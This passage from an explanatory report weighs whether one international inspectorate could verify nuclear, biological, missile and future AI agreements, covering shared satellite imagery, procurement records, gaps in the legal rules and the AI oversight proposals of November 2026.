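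The score needs some caution because Wan and colleagues chose the weights, and users of their online tool can change them and reorder the treaties. The score also measures what an agreement provides for, not whether inspectors have ever caught a violation. The biological convention gets nearly 19 points even though it has no inspectors.

A common body would inherit very unequal powers. If governments settle the depth of access separately for each treaty, its nuclear inspectors might be allowed into an enrichment plant while its biologists had no right to enter a laboratory. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to begin with reporting and triggers for further checks, because deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to obtain.

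### What separate agencies could share

Keeping the agencies separate could mean paying several times for the same work. Dorn argued that one team of image analysts and one communications network could serve inspectors under several treaties. Cleminson likewise complained that each treaty had its own verification mechanism, with little interplay between them.

Satellite images are the easiest resource to share across the three fields. After UNMOVIC left Iraq, its analysts in New York kept watching Muthanna, a former chemical weapons plant. They saw farming spread towards bunkers that had held nerve-agent munitions, which was useful for public health as well as weapons inspection. One team of analysts could in principle watch the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, the construction of a high-containment laboratory, and the substation of a new data centre. They could use the same satellites for all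 three, though they would need specialist advice on each.

Procurement records are also a good candidate. UNMOVIC planned to monitor Iraq's dual-use imports jointly with the IAEA, and the two linked their databases to look for patterns across disciplines. A front company might buy centrifuge parts one year and AI servers the next. Two agencies with separate records would each see one odd purchase, but inspectors with a shared record could connect them.

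Agencies could also agree on how to report uncertainty. *Weapons of Terror* says that inspectors should state what they could not resolve and let political bodies decide how much doubt to accept. A common scale for uncertainty would help governments see that "no evidence of a violation" is much stronger assurance after a measured plutonium balance than after a visit to a vaccine plant.

Intelligence is much harder to pool. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* argues that national services will never share everything with an international body, because they fear exposing their sources and methods. Those services can still direct inspectors to suspicious places, but sharing a tip with more agencies increases the number of people who could leak it.

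Sharing can also spread distrust. Iraq used allegations that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence as an excuse to expel its staff, which stopped the biological, chemical and missile inspections together. A scandal in a shared intelligence office could damage three agencies at once. But separation offers only limited protection. The IAEA's team in Iraq was separate from UNSCOM, and it too had to stop work in 1998, when American airstrikes made inspections impossible.

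Sharing images, procurement records and reporting standards would save money at little risk, but sharing raw intelligence or confidential site data probably would not be worth the danger. The savings would be small at first, because neither biology nor AI has an international inspectorate to share with.

### Missing rules

Some obstacles to a common body come from the objects being verified, and others from governments' failure to agree on a rule. Missiles are an example of the second kind. Inspectors can measure a missile's range, and UNMOVIC caught Iraq exceeding the 150 km limit the Security Council had set for it. But Findlay pointed out that no multilateral agreement limited other states' missiles, so a permanent UNMOVIC would have had expertise in missiles but no general legal basis for using it.

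| Object | Can inspectors check it? | Is there an international rule to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear material | Yes, with known errors | Yes, in most states |
| Missile range | Yes | No general limit |
| Pathogens | Rarely, because purpose matters | A ban, but no inspections |
| AI chips | Largely, if registered from the factory | No |
| Large training runs | Partly, with methods still under test | No |
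| Deletion of every copy of a model | No, unless inspectors controlled them all from the start | No |

A treaty could fix the problem with missiles and much of the problem with chips. It could give biological inspectors a right of entry, as the protocol that failed in 2001 would have done, but they would still struggle to prove what a culture was for. No treaty could enable inspectors to find every copy of a published model.

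The United States made a related point in 1988, when it cast the only vote against a UN study of verification. American diplomats did not see how the UN could study its role "in the abstract", before specific agreements had settled what needed checking. Dorn answered that the IAEA had built up its safeguards before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and that without them the treaty might have been long delayed.

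An organisation can develop methods, train inspectors and run voluntary trials before a treaty exists, and for AI this would save years. But it can't find violations until limits have been set. Even the early IAEA had nuclear material to count, and its agreements with particular states specified what to check.

### What the AI proposals of late 2026 would give inspectors

Three international initiatives from November 2026 call for some form of outside checking, but none has yet set a limit on chips, training runs or weights.

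Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. A verifier could ask to see the test reports and compare the alerts with incidents reported by journalists or whistleblowers. But a company that skipped a test could say it was not appropriate, and the Call sets no deadline that a verifier could use to show an alert was late. The Call also has no common risk limits, so even an alarming test result would not breach it. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

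On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Disclosures and independent checks would produce documents that a verifier could examine. Human oversight is harder to check because it has no unit of measurement and no agreed test. Governments could replace it with a more specific rule, such as requiring a named official to approve every training run above a stated size. Inspectors could then compare the approvals with a data centre's records.

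UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to asking for a verifier. On 23 November, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He left the rules for governments to negotiate. If they meet his deadline, an overseer could have rules to check compliance with by November 2027. Harack and colleagues thought the verification methods would need five years, a period that ends more than two years after that date.
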